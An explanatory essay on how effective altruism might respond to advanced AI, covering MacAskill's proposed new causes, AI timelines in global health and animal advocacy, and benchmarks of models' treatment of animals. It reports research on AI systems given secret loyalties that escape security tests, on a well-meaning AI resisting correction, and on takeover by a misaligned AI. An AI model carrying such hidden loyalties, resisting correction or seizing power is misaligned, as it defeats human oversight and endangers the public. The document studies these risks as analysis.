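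Two months later, in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill asked the EA movement to adopt an agenda like this. He proposed that it take on making the transition to a post-AGI society go well, as a major focus but not the only one. Some people thought EA should instead fade away now that AI safety had become a field of its own, and others wanted it to return to global health, animals and effective giving.

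The existing menu, as he described it, had five items: global health and development, factory farming, AI safety, biorisk and "meta" work that supports the others. His illustrative new menu keeps these and adds eleven:

- AI character
- AI welfare, or how to treat digital minds
- AI rights, both economic and political
- epistemic disruption, including persuasion by AI
- AI tools that help people reason, decide and cooperate
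- AI-enabled coups
- preserving democracy
- gradual disempowerment
- space governance
- s-risks, or risks of astronomical amounts of suffering
- macrostrategy, the study of which large-scale considerations should guide everything else

AI character is the set of dispositions a company gives its models, including when they refuse a request and whether they challenge a user's bad plan. Companies write many of these down in documents called model specs or constitutions.

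AI welfare concerns whether people can harm AI systems and, if so, what people would owe them. MacAskill expects nearly all future beings to be digital, because software can copy itself quickly and needs no atmosphere, so early laws could affect most lives ever lived. He treats the economic and political rights of AIs as a separate problem. AIs would soon outnumber human voters if they could vote, and they could never refuse to work if people owned them like software.

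An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power by a small group, or even one person, using AI in place of soldiers and officials. In a paper listed in Forethought's *Our research*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe how developers could give AI systems a secret loyalty that security tests miss and that emerges only after a military has deployed them. They recommend auditing for hidden loyalties and using more than one supplier for critical systems.

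One of the grand challenges is epistemic disruption, or damage to public reasoning. MacAskill also worries about partisan AI advisers that confirm what each person already believes. The same technology could help people reason, so he lists that use as a separate area.

In gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence without anyone seizing it. As AI takes over work, administration and culture, institutions depend less on people and may stop serving them. One commenter on the essay thought this scenario was coherent but very unlikely, because it requires AI to stay very imperfectly aligned for a long time. He expected AI to either become fully loyal to whoever controls it or take over outright.

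Space governance covers who may claim resources beyond Earth. MacAskill expects the default to be "seizers keepers," which could decide the fate of nearly everything humanity will ever be able to use. Forethought has since estimated the likelihood of a nearer danger, that the first country to industrialize space might shut others out. It gives about an 85 percent chance that this country gains a large lead from which others can recover, and about a 5 percent chance that it gains a decisive advantage.

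Some of the eleven additions predate the AI transition. The Future of Humanity Institute worked on macrostrategy, and many people have long tried to protect democracy. One commenter pointed out that AI ethicists outside EA were already working on some of these issues. The new claim is that these causes belong in EA's portfolio and should have people working on them now.

MacAskill suggested how much of the movement's attention should shift to new causes. At least 30 percent of its courses would cover areas beyond AI safety, biorisk, animals and global health. About 15 percent of its people would work mainly outside the traditional causes, rising to 30 percent or more, and at least half would consider moving into such work within a few years. About half of online debate would be about the transition to a post-AGI society. He set this share higher because the ideas are fresher and AI already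 attracts more interest.

### What people objected to

The essay was popular on the EA Forum, but the shortage of organizations, which MacAskill had acknowledged when discussing students, affects the whole proposal. He compared the situation to that of AI takeover risk around 2014. One commenter worried less about the shortage of jobs than about who would fill them. The commenter argued that in such young fields, with little mentorship or feedback, an average recruit could send the work in a bad direction, while anyone wise enough to avoid that would also be valuable in AI safety. Money seemed to be less of a constraint, since an Open Philanthropy grantmaker replied that the team was open to funding more of this work than it received applications for. The immediate need, then, is for a few people who can start organizations, far fewer than 15 percent of the movement.

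Nick Laing, who had also criticized the 80,000 Hours pivot, objected to judging EA by its ideas. GiveWell had raised $310 million in a year from donors other than Open Philanthropy, and campaigners were making progress against factory farming. He argued that good organizations take decades to build and that people who have spent years becoming useful in one cause shouldn't move on too quickly. MacAskill answered that he valued ideas only for the good they do. He expects more change in the next two decades than in the last two centuries, so it would be surprising if the right priorities stayed the same. That is a good reason to keep looking for new causes, but a weaker reason for an experienced malaria specialist to leave the field.

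MacAskill also argued that EA had become "intellectually adrift" and that new questions would revive it. Another commenter was unconvinced, arguing that the movement's health matters only if it helps people do good.

The deepest disagreement was about AI takeover. A commenter who expects superintelligence to take control of the future from humans, for good or ill, thought most of the new areas mattered only if they made a friendly superintelligence more likely. Ord replied that other areas can still matter when the risk of takeover is high. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance of takeover and, if humanity escapes it, a 90 percent chance of wasting the future. The expected value is then 1 percent of the maximum. Eliminating either risk raises it to 10 percent, whereas halving both raises it to about 30 percent.

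MacAskill then tried numbers less favorable to his own view, with a 90 percent risk of takeover and a surviving future that loses only half its value. Eliminating the takeover risk would raise the expected value from 5 to 50 percent, and halving both problems would raise it to 41 percent. He thought halving both would probably be easier than eliminating takeover. But this argument is about how a whole movement should divide its effort. With the same numbers, halving only the takeover risk adds 22.5 percentage points, while halving only the loss of quality adds 2.5. To justify a career spent on quality instead of takeover, one person would need to find the work on quality nine times easier.

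Wei Dai, a former cryptography researcher, doubted that people could solve these problems in time. Answering questions about AI welfare may depend on understanding consciousness, which philosophers have failed to explain for centuries. He feared that a movement devoted to such problems would become overconfident in its solutions, since its members' jobs and status would depend on them, and that this would weaken support for a long pause in AI development.

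MacAskill favors slowing the intelligence explosion too, but he thinks the first months of delay do the most good. He thinks stretching it from six months to a year does at least as much good as stretching it from ten years to twenty, and is far easier to achieve. Dai replied that this may be wrong when several problems must all be solved. In one of his examples, the chance of solving a single problem is 50 percent with no pause, 75 percent with a ten-year pause and 87.5 percent with a twenty-year pause, so the second decade helps half as much as the first. The chances of solving four such problems are 6, 32 and 59 percent, so the second decade helps slightly more than the first, and a one-year pause adds less than two percentage points.

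Dai's and MacAskill's curves are both invented. The choice between them affects what people should campaign for, because a movement that accepts Dai's curve should put most of its effort into a long pause. Forethought's Avi Parrack has since argued that the United States could probably slow down without falling behind China, because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI.

Someone already working on gradual disempowerment raised a different worry. He said he wouldn't press a button that doubled the number of people in these areas if all the newcomers thought like consequentialists, who judge actions by their outcomes. He argued that consequentialists tend to think about individuals and could miss how whole cultures and institutions change. MacAskill replied that EA shouldn't be the only hub, but that almost nobody else was doing the work. He compared the situation to early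 AI alignment research, which also came almost entirely from one community.

### AI character and the projects of 2026

Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* narrows the list to projects people could set up, ordered roughly by how much each one excited Forethought's researchers. The first is an independent organization to evaluate AI character. It would test whether models are honest, consider other people's interests and refuse the right requests. It would also compare the results with what each developer promised in its model spec, and suggest better specs. The second project, automated macrostrategy, would begin by testing how well AI can do big-picture research. Forethought was already working on character evaluation and space governance.

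AI character is a good place to start because people already use these systems every day. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), MacAskill said that shaping AI character amounts to choosing the personality of "the entire world's workforce," including the advisers of heads of state. Only a few people at each company make those choices, and Google DeepMind reportedly had no team dedicated to them. Character may matter most in rare situations, such as a constitutional crisis or the design of the next generation of AI.

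How far an AI should push back is harder to decide. An AI that worked like a hammer would never object to how it was used, while one with goals entirely its own might help only when it wanted to. MacAskill wants something in between, where an AI could have broad, uncontroversial drives, such as prompting users to think about others, without promoting a particular moral view. Wiblin objected that many people would find it creepy to be nudged by an adviser whose values came from someone else. Under MacAskill's approach, developers decide what counts as uncontroversial, and an independent evaluator would help by letting outsiders see those decisions.

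Giving an AI good values can also conflict with safety, because an AI that cares about doing good might resist people who want to correct it. MacAskill therefore doesn't want character to replace the methods that let humans stay in control. He thinks good values could limit the damage if control failed. An AI that cared somewhat about people might take power and still leave them a flourishing society on Earth. He admits this hope is limited, because developers who had failed badly enough to allow a takeover would probably have failed to give the AI good values too.

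One proposed trait, aversion to risk in acquiring resources, would serve both aims. MacAskill and Elliott Thornley want developers to give AIs this trait so that a misaligned AI would prefer a sure payment to a gamble on taking over. Suppose an AI has an even chance of seizing a world economy that MacAskill puts at a quadrillion dollars. If it values every dollar equally, people would have to offer it $500 trillion to cooperate. Mild risk aversion isn't enough, since an AI whose satisfaction grew with the square root of its money would still require $250 trillion. But if the first million dollars supplied 63 percent of all the satisfaction money could give it, and each further million supplied 63 percent of the remainder, it would settle for about $700,000.

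People would have to make such an offer believable, though. An AI can't sue a company that breaks its promise, and it may suspect that the offer is a test. MacAskill suggests that dedicated nonprofits could guarantee payment, and that companies could adopt phrases they commit never to use deceptively. It remains unclear whether training can produce the right kind of caution, and whether that caution would last as the AI became more capable.

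Forethought's later papers discuss what belongs in a model spec and how today's choices might persist. James Tillman argues that training data, company procedures, users' habits and public expectations could all carry a behavior designed for a present-day chatbot into a far more powerful system. If he is right, work on character brings benefits that begin soon and may last a long time, a combination few other causes can offer. If companies rewrite their specs from scratch for each new generation, most of the lasting benefit would be lost, but an evaluator would still be useful for the models of the day.

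Researchers in the newer work are also still far from agreeing on what to aim for. MacAskill wants to avoid committing to any final vision and prefers "viatopia," his term for a state in which society keeps its options open and can steer toward a good future. Oscar Delaney and Mia Taylor, also writing for Forethought, propose that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" to enforce a narrow universal code on whatever settlement it founds. This could stop a distant colony from creating vast suffering, but they acknowledge that it would also require pervasive surveillance and could lock in a mistake across the galaxy.

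## What happens to global health and development work?

Global health and development work has continued alongside the newer causes. While MacAskill was asking EA to take on space governance and AI character, GiveWell was expanding its existing work on malaria, vaccination and nutrition. It approved $418 million in grants in the year to January 2026 (GiveWell 2026), making more than twice as many grants as the year before and supporting twice as many organizations, 69 in all. It expects to give about $1 billion in 2026.

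People disagree about how global health and development work should respond to AI. Some want to spend faster on programs that save lives within a year or two, because those benefits will probably arrive before the transition. Others expect AI to bring the cures and economic growth that poor countries need, which would make slow projects with the same aims less valuable. Many development researchers worry that poor countries will miss out on the gains, and want to influence who gets them. Plenty of people in global health carry on as before, because they doubt the forecasts or because the forecasts make no difference to their work.

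### Programs that work quickly

The forum post *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions* divides programs into fast ones, such as pain relief, which helps at once but has little lasting effect, and slow ones, such as education, which raises a person's income for decades. If AGI were certain to arrive in a year and nothing done beforehand would matter afterward, a donor should give only to fast programs.

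When the timing of the transition is less certain, slow programs can still be the better choice. In the post's main example, the best fast program does five times as much good as the best slow one in its first year, but only a quarter as much in the long run. If the slow program does one unit of good in its first year, it therefore does about 20 in total, against five for the fast one. Suppose the slow program's benefits fade steadily and would end at the transition, which has a 10 percent chance of happening each year. The slow program still does about 6.7 units of good on average. The fast program becomes the better choice only when the yearly chance reaches about 15 percent, which means an even chance of a transition within five years. The post therefore recommends only slightly more spending on fast programs, along with preparations to spend everything quickly if there is clear warning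 that AGI is close.

Saving a child from malaria doesn't fit either category, because the medicine works within weeks but the child may live for decades. It is also one of the cheapest ways to save a life. According to GiveWell's *How Much Does It Cost To Save a Life?*, about $3,000 spent on seasonal malaria medicine in Nigeria prevents one death. Each monthly treatment costs $1.37 and a child gets 4.4 on average, so the program spends about $6 per child and treats about 500 children for each life saved. Giving What We Can's *We should’ve done it in 1955* gives GiveWell's average as $5,000 per child saved from malaria.

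Bednets take somewhat longer. In May 2026, GiveWell approved the $276 million grant for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), but families will receive them between 2027 and 2029. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* explains that earlier campaigns ran late because the government didn't have the money for a full round at the start. Committing the money early should prevent such delays, but the average child will get protection about three years after the grant decision. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2028 should therefore count some of these nets as arriving after it.

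The table applies the survival formula from the section on near dates to four kinds of program. Here h is the yearly chance of the transition, and r is the share of a late benefit that survives it. The delays for vaccine research and schooling are illustrative.

| Program | When the benefits arrive | Share kept if h = 0.02, r = 0 | Share kept if h = 0.10, r = 0 | Share kept if h = 0.10, r = 0.5 |
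|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal malaria medicine | Within about six months | 99% | 95% | 98% |
| Nets in the DRC | After about three years | 94% | 74% | 87% |
| Basic research for a vaccine | After 20 years | 67% | 14% | 57% |
| Schooling that raises earnings | From year 8 to year 48 | 59% | 11% | 56% |

GiveWell measures how much good a program does per dollar as a multiple of a fixed benchmark. Early in 2026 it lowered the minimum for funding from eight times the benchmark to six. If h is 0.10 and r is zero, a schooling program would have to be about 52 times as good as the benchmark in a world without AI to match malaria medicine that just meets the minimum. If half of the late benefit survives, the schooling program would have to be only 10 or 11 times as good.

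Policies that raise economic growth are even more sensitive to the date of the transition, because their benefits build up over time. Suppose a reform adds $1 to a country's income in its first year, $2 in its second and so on. It would produce an average of about $2,500 before the transition if h is 0.02, but only $100 if h is 0.10. The value of saving lives from malaria falls very little by comparison, so people with very different timelines can agree to fund it. According to Coefficient Giving's announcement of its $1 billion allocation to GiveWell's recommendations, two of its leaders "do not have the same timelines," but they supported the same increase.

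Research can also be quicker than the table suggests. GiveWell (2026) expects the first results of a trial of preventive malaria medicine in mid- to late 2027, and the grants that follow could reach children in 2028 or 2029. That isn't much slower than the nets. Testing an existing drug in a new region takes far less time to benefit people than searching for a new vaccine, though both count as research.

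### What a saved child gains

The table counts the full value of a saved life on the day the child would have died, but the AI transition may well come during the years the child goes on to live.

Suppose the child would live another 60 years in a world without transformative AI, and that h is 0.10. If the transition were certain to kill everyone, the child would gain only about 10 years on average. If it had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone and otherwise changed nothing, the child would gain 55. But if a successful transition also brought better medicine that gave the child six more years of life, those years would make up for the 10 percent chance of extinction. If the chance of extinction were 50 percent, a successful transition would have to add 50 years.

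An AI transition that comes soon can make saving a life more or less valuable, depending mostly on the risk of catastrophe. Someone who thinks that risk is low and expects large advances in medicine should value a child's survival more than GiveWell does, because a child saved from malaria in 2028 could benefit from a cure discovered in 2035.

Someone pessimistic about the AI transition could still fund the nets in the DRC. GiveWell estimates that the nets will prevent 67,000 deaths, at about $4,100 of the grant per death, though other funders pay much of the cost of distributing them. That comes to about $69 per year of life if each person saved lives another 60 years, or $75 if they live another 55, both below the $100 that Coefficient now accepts for a year of healthy life. The cost would pass $100 only if the transition had more than about a 38 percent chance of killing everyone, and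 people who believe that would probably rather fund AI safety research.

The health evidence behind the estimate is also much firmer than any forecast of AI. GiveWell compared child deaths in neighboring households across provincial borders where only one side had recently received nets, and found that the campaigns reduced both malaria and deaths. It asked an independent researcher to repeat the analysis and is still reviewing the results. The benefits of a net don't last long. More than 80 percent of infants slept under nets just after a campaign, but only about half did two years later. This short life makes coverage expensive to maintain in an ordinary world, but it matters much less if the transition comes soon, since few nets would still have useful years left by then.

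### If AI cures diseases and ends poverty

For people who expect the transition to go well, the main question is what is still worth doing before it. Planned Obsolescence's *The costs of caution* argues that if people could have cured cancer by 2200 without AI, there is a good chance of a cure within years of the arrival of AI that can do researchers' work. *Should recent ai progress change the plans of people*, another forum post, applies similar reasoning to income. If industry soon runs on AI and the economy grows extremely fast, donors should be much less excited about deworming, because much of its value comes from higher earnings many years after a child takes the pills.

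GiveWell discounts future income when it compares programs, partly because major events could change the world radically. The 2022 post *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* explains that this possibility accounted for 1.4 points of GiveWell's 4 percent yearly discount rate. If those 1.4 points covered only transformative AI, and AI eliminated all later benefits of the programs, they would imply a 50 percent chance of a transition within about 50 years. Many AI safety researchers expect one far sooner.

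Suppose deworming raises a child's earnings by the same amount each year from year 8 to year 48. Changing the 1.4 points to 10 would cut the present value of those gains by four-fifths, from about 14 times one year's gain to about three times. But if half of the later gains survived the transition, the present value would fall by only a fifth.

The choice of discount rate matters much less for programs that save lives. Sanjay Joshi of SoGive, a group that analyzes charities, noted that GiveWell discounted future prevented deaths by only 0.5 percent a year in its model of one vaccination program. GiveWell later commissioned Rethink Priorities to review its discount rate, and the mid-2023 review drew on conversations with 15 experts and stakeholders. A donor who thinks AI will arrive soon can give to malaria programs instead of deworming without waiting for GiveWell to change the rate.

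The case against slow projects is weaker in the poorest countries, because new technology may take years to reach them. Neglected tropical diseases cause about 12 percent of the world's disease burden but attract less than 1 percent of research spending, according to Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026). AI could make it much cheaper to discover drugs for these diseases, but companies would still have little reason to look for them. Somebody would also have to run the trials, get approval and deliver the drugs to remote villages, so slow work on trials and delivery would keep much of its value.

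### A clinical assistant in Nairobi

AI tools already give some idea of how much patients can gain from better information when clinics stay the same. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied AI Consult, a program at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year of supervised practice. AI Consult reads an officer's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer has to read a red warning but can ignore the advice.

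The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics and compared officers who had the tool with officers who didn't. Independent physicians who read the records found that officers with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of their patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the other patients, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Several members of the research team worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which made the underlying model.

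A stronger test, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), ran from April to July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. They enrolled 9,691 patients and asked experts to judge whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 percent) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 percent) whose officers didn't. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool. But the plausible range ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher, so the trial didn't show a benefit.

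Officers with the tool did write better records, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans, but they often disregarded its warnings. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated about 92 percent of them safe and appropriate and 4 percent unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20 percent of these cases, partly in 57 percent and not at all in 23 percent. The experts thought the officer's choice was justified in just 28 percent.

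The trial doesn't rule out a useful effect, because few treatments failed in either group, and a bigger trial could show whether there is one. If the tool prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, as the researchers' model suggested, its computing would cost about four cents per patient, or $8 per failure prevented. The effect might also differ elsewhere. Penda already had electronic records, and a simpler set of automated reminders had raised its officers' compliance with national guidelines from 40 percent to over 90 percent. Many clinics have neither, so they may have more errors to prevent but be less able to use the tool. A newer model would probably give better advice than GPT-4o, which Penda used in the first study, but the advice would help patients only if officers acted on it.

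### Will poor countries be left out?

Rethink Priorities considers what AI would do under three of the explanations economists have given for why nations are poor. One is geography, such as heat, poor soil and tropical disease. AI looks most promising under this explanation, since better diagnosis, crop breeding and weather forecasts all address a lack of information. Its earlier research found that weather forecasts sent by text message had raised farmers' yields by up to 66 percent in sub-Saharan Africa.

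Other economists blame bad institutions, which AI could make worse. A government that can watch its citizens cheaply has less need to win them over with schools and clinics. Rulers have often improved public services because they depended on a productive workforce, and automation would weaken that dependence. Demand for minerals could also strengthen corrupt governments. The DRC, where GiveWell is buying so many nets, dominates the world's cobalt supply but is still among the poorest countries.

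Other economists emphasize trade. Countries such as South Korea grew rich by moving workers from farms into factories that made cheap goods for export. If robots make those goods just as cheaply in rich countries, companies have less reason to build factories in poor ones. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, cites estimates that automation could eliminate up to 60 percent of garment jobs in Bangladesh by 2030. AI also threatens jobs in call centers and software services, which had looked like an alternative to manufacturing for countries such as India and the Philippines.

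Rethink Priorities concludes that the constraints AI can most clearly relieve may not be the ones that hold back long-run growth. That seems right for AI that improves gradually. But the report doesn't focus on superintelligence, and it cites economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise productivity by only about 1 percent over a decade. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are even roughly right about the speed of change, the world could soon have more than enough wealth to end poverty. The main obstacle would then be political, since the owners of that wealth would have to share it.

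The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) is more hopeful. It announces a report finding that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if governments act quickly to improve electricity, internet connections, skills and institutions. Rethink Priorities doubts that many countries will meet such conditions, so the two disagree more about how governments will act than about AI's potential.

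The Bank also finds that automation threatens about 4.5 percent of jobs in developing countries and over three times that share in rich ones. These figures are somewhat reassuring about layoffs but are a poor measure of whether the gap between countries will grow. When a company automates a factory in Ohio instead of opening one in Kenya, Kenya loses a chance to industrialize even though no Kenyan is laid off. Rich countries may also gain more from automation because AI can do more of their work. But if AI makes rich countries much richer, they may buy more of whatever poor countries can still sell.

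Researchers who are hopeful about AI and those who aren't give similar advice on technology. In an overview of its *World Development Report 2026*, the World Bank says that countries don't need to build their own giant models but must adapt existing ones to local languages and institutions. The forum post *AI and the future of development* agrees, noting that a leading model costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to build. Adaptation would not give countries control over the technology, though, and Rethink Priorities warns that countries that rely on foreign AI for health or finance could come under pressure from the companies or governments that supply it.

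MacAskill wants people in global development to ask how the AI transition can be structured to benefit the poor, and Coefficient Giving has begun to fund some of that work. Its request for proposals, *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, closed in August 2026 and offers $10 million to $30 million in total. Suggested projects include redesigning tax systems for countries where income from labor shrinks, tracking how AI affects outsourcing jobs, and designing an international institution to get the benefits of AI to the poor. The request excludes projects that simply use AI as a tool for health or education, which Coefficient funds separately.

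One of its ideas is to build the capacity to run clinical trials and approve drugs in poor countries before AI produces many new treatments. Unlike most slow projects, this one would be worth more after the transition than before it. If it takes five years and h is 0.10, there is a 39 percent chance that the transition comes before it is ready. Even then, the capacity would be useful as soon as it was finished, because there would already be new drugs to approve. Work of this kind is still small, and even $30 million is only 3 percent of what Coefficient allocated to GiveWell's recommendations in the same year.

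Rethink Priorities recommends that funders pay more attention to trade, industrial policy and the rules on who can use AI inventions. It also advises them to check whether a government is willing to act before giving it AI tools. For example, software that detects tax evasion achieves little if officials won't tax powerful people. The Center for Global Development has also started an AI initiative, led by Han Sheng Chia. In one of the center's podcasts, he discussed nearer-term uses, such as chatbots for new mothers and tutoring for children.

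### Carrying on as before

In the forum discussion *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas?*, someone who works for the Against Malaria Foundation said that AGI timelines don't matter day to day, because their job is to make bednet distributions more efficient and AGI doesn't help with that yet. That is reasonable even for someone who expects AGI soon, since nets lose so little value if it comes. GiveWell's explanation of the DRC grant covers child deaths, how long nets last and gaps in other funding, but doesn't discuss AI timelines.

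Uncertainty about AI timelines matters more for projects whose benefits take longer to arrive. Ambitious Impact (AIM), which trains people to start charities, devoted two of the three rounds of its 2026 program to farmed animals and global health. AIM's *Introducing our newest charity recommendations* covers sugary drinks, among other problems. Sugary drinks contribute to diabetes and heart disease, which can take decades to develop, so much of the benefit of a policy against them would come long after it passed. A founder who expects transformative AI within ten years should ask whether AI is likely to make diabetes easy to treat by then, and whether poor countries could afford the treatment.

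AI is also changing global health through the money it makes for donors. Lewars (2026), in *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history*, estimates that the DRC nets do about 16 times as much good per dollar as GiveWell's benchmark, well above the minimum of six. He expects wealth from AI companies to fully fund the best opportunities GiveWell finds, and suggests that large donors look beyond these, including to education and economic growth. He acknowledges that he manages a fund that would benefit if they did. Education and growth programs are among those that would lose the most value if transformative AI comes soon, so a donor who takes his advice has to believe either that it will come later or that much of the benefit would last after it arrives.

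## What happens to animal advocacy?

Malaria nets protect children within about three years of a grant, but some of the biggest victories for farm animals took most of a decade to help them. In a cage-free campaign, advocates press a company to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a certain date. McDonald's promised in 2015 to make the change in its US restaurants within ten years, and finished in early 2024. Campaigners also used such promises to win state laws that forced companies to comply, including some that might never have kept their promises.

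An early AI transition would greatly reduce the value of this strategy. Suppose a company promises to give up cages in nine years, the change lasts until the transition, and nothing after the transition counts. If the chance of a transition is 2 percent a year, each hen's place provides an average of about 42 years of cage-free life. At 10 percent a year, it provides about four. Broken promises matter less, since even if one company in five never complies, the average falls only from about four years to a little over three.

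A ten-year cage-free campaign could still be worth starting, although some advocates conclude that nobody should start one now. Karnofsky estimated that cage-free campaigns cost about one cent per year of hen life, so even if an early transition destroyed nine-tenths of the benefit, a year would cost only ten cents. Advocates could also ask for shorter deadlines. At the 10 percent rate, a promise due in two years provides about eight years of cage-free life, twice as much as one due in nine.

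*A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare* (2025) warns that work aimed at a fairly normal future may be a bet that AI will arrive late or change little. It adds that advocates may be able to achieve less in such a future, because they wouldn't have advanced AI to help them, and a nuclear war that stopped AI progress might have derailed animal advocacy too.

### Why AI might matter more than any campaign

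Advocates who put AI first do so mostly because its effects could last so long. If a lock-in would preserve factory farming at its present scale for 1,000 years, a project that reduced the probability of that outcome by 0.01 percentage points would prevent, on average, a tenth of a year of factory farming. A campaign that ended the suffering of 1 percent of farmed animals for ten years would do the same amount of good. But nobody can measure such a small change in probability the way advocates can count the hens that leave cages.

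Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, suggest that animal suffering could dominate the moral value of the far future if digital minds can't suffer and people take animals to other planets. Nobody has evidence for either condition. Because the future could be so large, the argument depends on tiny probabilities, as the case for longtermism does.

*Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* (2025) relies on a more modest claim, that AGI is likely enough to arrive soon for advocates to take the possibility seriously. Forecasting groups and expert polls often gave a 25 percent chance of AGI by dates ranging from 2026 to 2032, although progress could stall.

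### Cheap protein

Optimists hope that AI will make alternative proteins, such as plant-based products and cultivated meat grown from animal cells, cheaper than conventional meat. If AI researchers solved the remaining technical problems, livestock farms might lose their customers without anyone changing their views on farming animals.

*How should we adapt animal advocacy to near-term AGI?* (2025) proposes funding protein research and building production infrastructure now. It argues that AGI could then expand production rapidly, and that the investment would help animals even if AGI never came. Such a slow project could be worth more after the transition than before it, unlike a pledge that the transition makes irrelevant.

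Lewis Bollard, who runs the farm animal program at Coefficient Giving, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the end of factory farming is "far from inevitable," because the world factory-farms about 2 percent more animals every year. At that rate, the number would rise 22 percent in ten years and double in 35.

The EA Forum's *AI x Animals* index includes other skeptical posts. One from March 2026 argues that AGI wouldn't necessarily solve cultivated meat, and one from June argues that AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete. Even cheap substitutes would have to be legal, and people would have to want to eat them. If AI also makes conventional meat cheaper, substitutes will have to beat a falling price.

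### More efficient factory farms

Lewis Bollard expects AI to help factory farms first. In Good Ventures' *Lewis Bollard on the 7 most promising ways to end factory farming*, he says farms are now limited by how far they can push animals' biology. AI could remove that limit by modeling which animals would survive faster growth or worse conditions. In a newsletter on the Open Philanthropy site, he called himself pessimistic about the near term and a bit more optimistic about the longer run.

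*The impacts of AI on animal advocacy* (Taylor and colleagues, Animal Charity Evaluators, 2025) reports that major animal farming companies are exploring ways to use AI. Rethink Priorities has published two studies of AI in aquaculture, one on innovation and one on deployment. AI that can monitor animals underwater could make it practical to farm species that are now hard to keep alive. This is a prediction, but the harm would be serious if it came true.

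Farms already use cameras and sensors to track individual animals, a practice known as precision livestock farming. The same system could find a sick pig sooner or let a farmer crowd more pigs into a building. One 2024 proposal is for advocates to campaign for restrictions on the practice. A rule could do the most good before farms buy the equipment, because owners will have money at stake afterward. But a blanket restriction might also block the uses that reduce suffering, so advocates need to know whether the technology prevents more suffering than it causes.

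*How could AI affect different animal advocacy interventions?* (2025) suggests that AI could help advocates choose which company to target and what to ask for. The animal industry has access to the same tools, but protein startups and advocacy groups might adapt faster than farms with expensive, inflexible buildings. Those buildings could also slow the end of factory farming, because owners have a reason to keep using them after better products appear. Plant Based News' *AI And Animals* describes a documentary by the group Animal Ethics about how AI could either strengthen the animal movement or produce "factory farming 2.0."

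### Testing what models say about animals

People also ask AI models for recipes, advice on pets and opinions about slaughter methods. If the models treat animals' interests as unimportant, millions of users may absorb that attitude. According to *Speciesism in AI* (2025), language models reliably recognize speciesist statements, which devalue animals because of their species, but often judge them morally acceptable, especially when they concern farmed animals. On a standard questionnaire, though, the models expressed less speciesism than human participants.

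The main early test was AnimalHarmBench, which combined 50 kinds of animal with 50 scenarios and scored models' answers for harm. *Road to AnimalHarmBench* (2025) explains that the benchmark's developers considered measuring speciesism, but doubted that AI companies or society would want models that minimized it. Because every scenario had to fit every animal, the questions were generic and couldn't cover topics like milk or eggs.

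Its successor, AnimalHarmBench 2.0, is now called ANIMA. It began with 26 questions, more detailed than those in the earlier benchmark, on subjects from farming to fictional species, and now has 115. Another AI model grades each answer pass or fail on whichever of 13 ethical dimensions apply, and the score is the average.

ANIMA is better at ranking models than at showing how good any of them is. *An empirical review of the Animal Harm Benchmark* (2026) tested it on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. The model scored about 0.84 when told to oppose speciesism and about 0.56 when told to be an orthodox Cartesian dualist, who believes animals have no minds. Without instructions it scored 0.79, which looks close to the best possible result, even though the model often recommended leather and other animal products without mentioning the animals.

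A later paper, *Do LLMs Hold Their Values?* (Luong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tests whether a model keeps its position when the user argues back. It uses 1,088 scenarios, such as a user asking which bark collar to buy. The model answers, gives its view on the animal's welfare, and then faces three rounds of opposing arguments, for example that a practice is traditional or that stricter standards would ruin farmers. Four of the seven models changed rank between the first answer and the pressure rounds, with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite falling from fifth to last.

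The scores for holding a position are less reliable than the design. Three experts who rated 40 of the conversations barely agreed with one another, and on a scale from 0 to 1, the AI judge scored models 0.27 points higher than the experts did. The models defended pets most strongly, wild animals less strongly, and farmed animals and invertebrates least. That order is more believable than any single score because it matches the finding about speciesism.

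### Testing what models do

Models increasingly act for people as well as advise them. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) gave ten models tools to search for and buy tickets in 13 destinations. A user might ask for an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, where the choices include a bullfight, a flamenco show and a tour of the cathedral roof. A model choosing at random would pick an option without animal exploitation 65 percent of the time on average.

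None did better than that. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 64.7 percent, while GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 scored 19 percent. GPT-5.2 was also among the weakest, although it had ranked first of ten models on CaML's *MORU*, a question-and-answer test of compassion toward people and digital minds. A model that reasons well about compassion may not act on it when completing a task.

The harmful option was always the closest match to the user's request, so models could score below chance without preferring cruelty. A human travel agent might book the same option, but nobody has yet run the comparison. Models avoided booking a swim with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83 percent of the time, but avoided an Orlando marine park only 1 percent of the time. They generally did better on activities where public discussion focused more on animal welfare. With only 13 scenarios, this is weak evidence that models learn their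 concern for animals from what people write.

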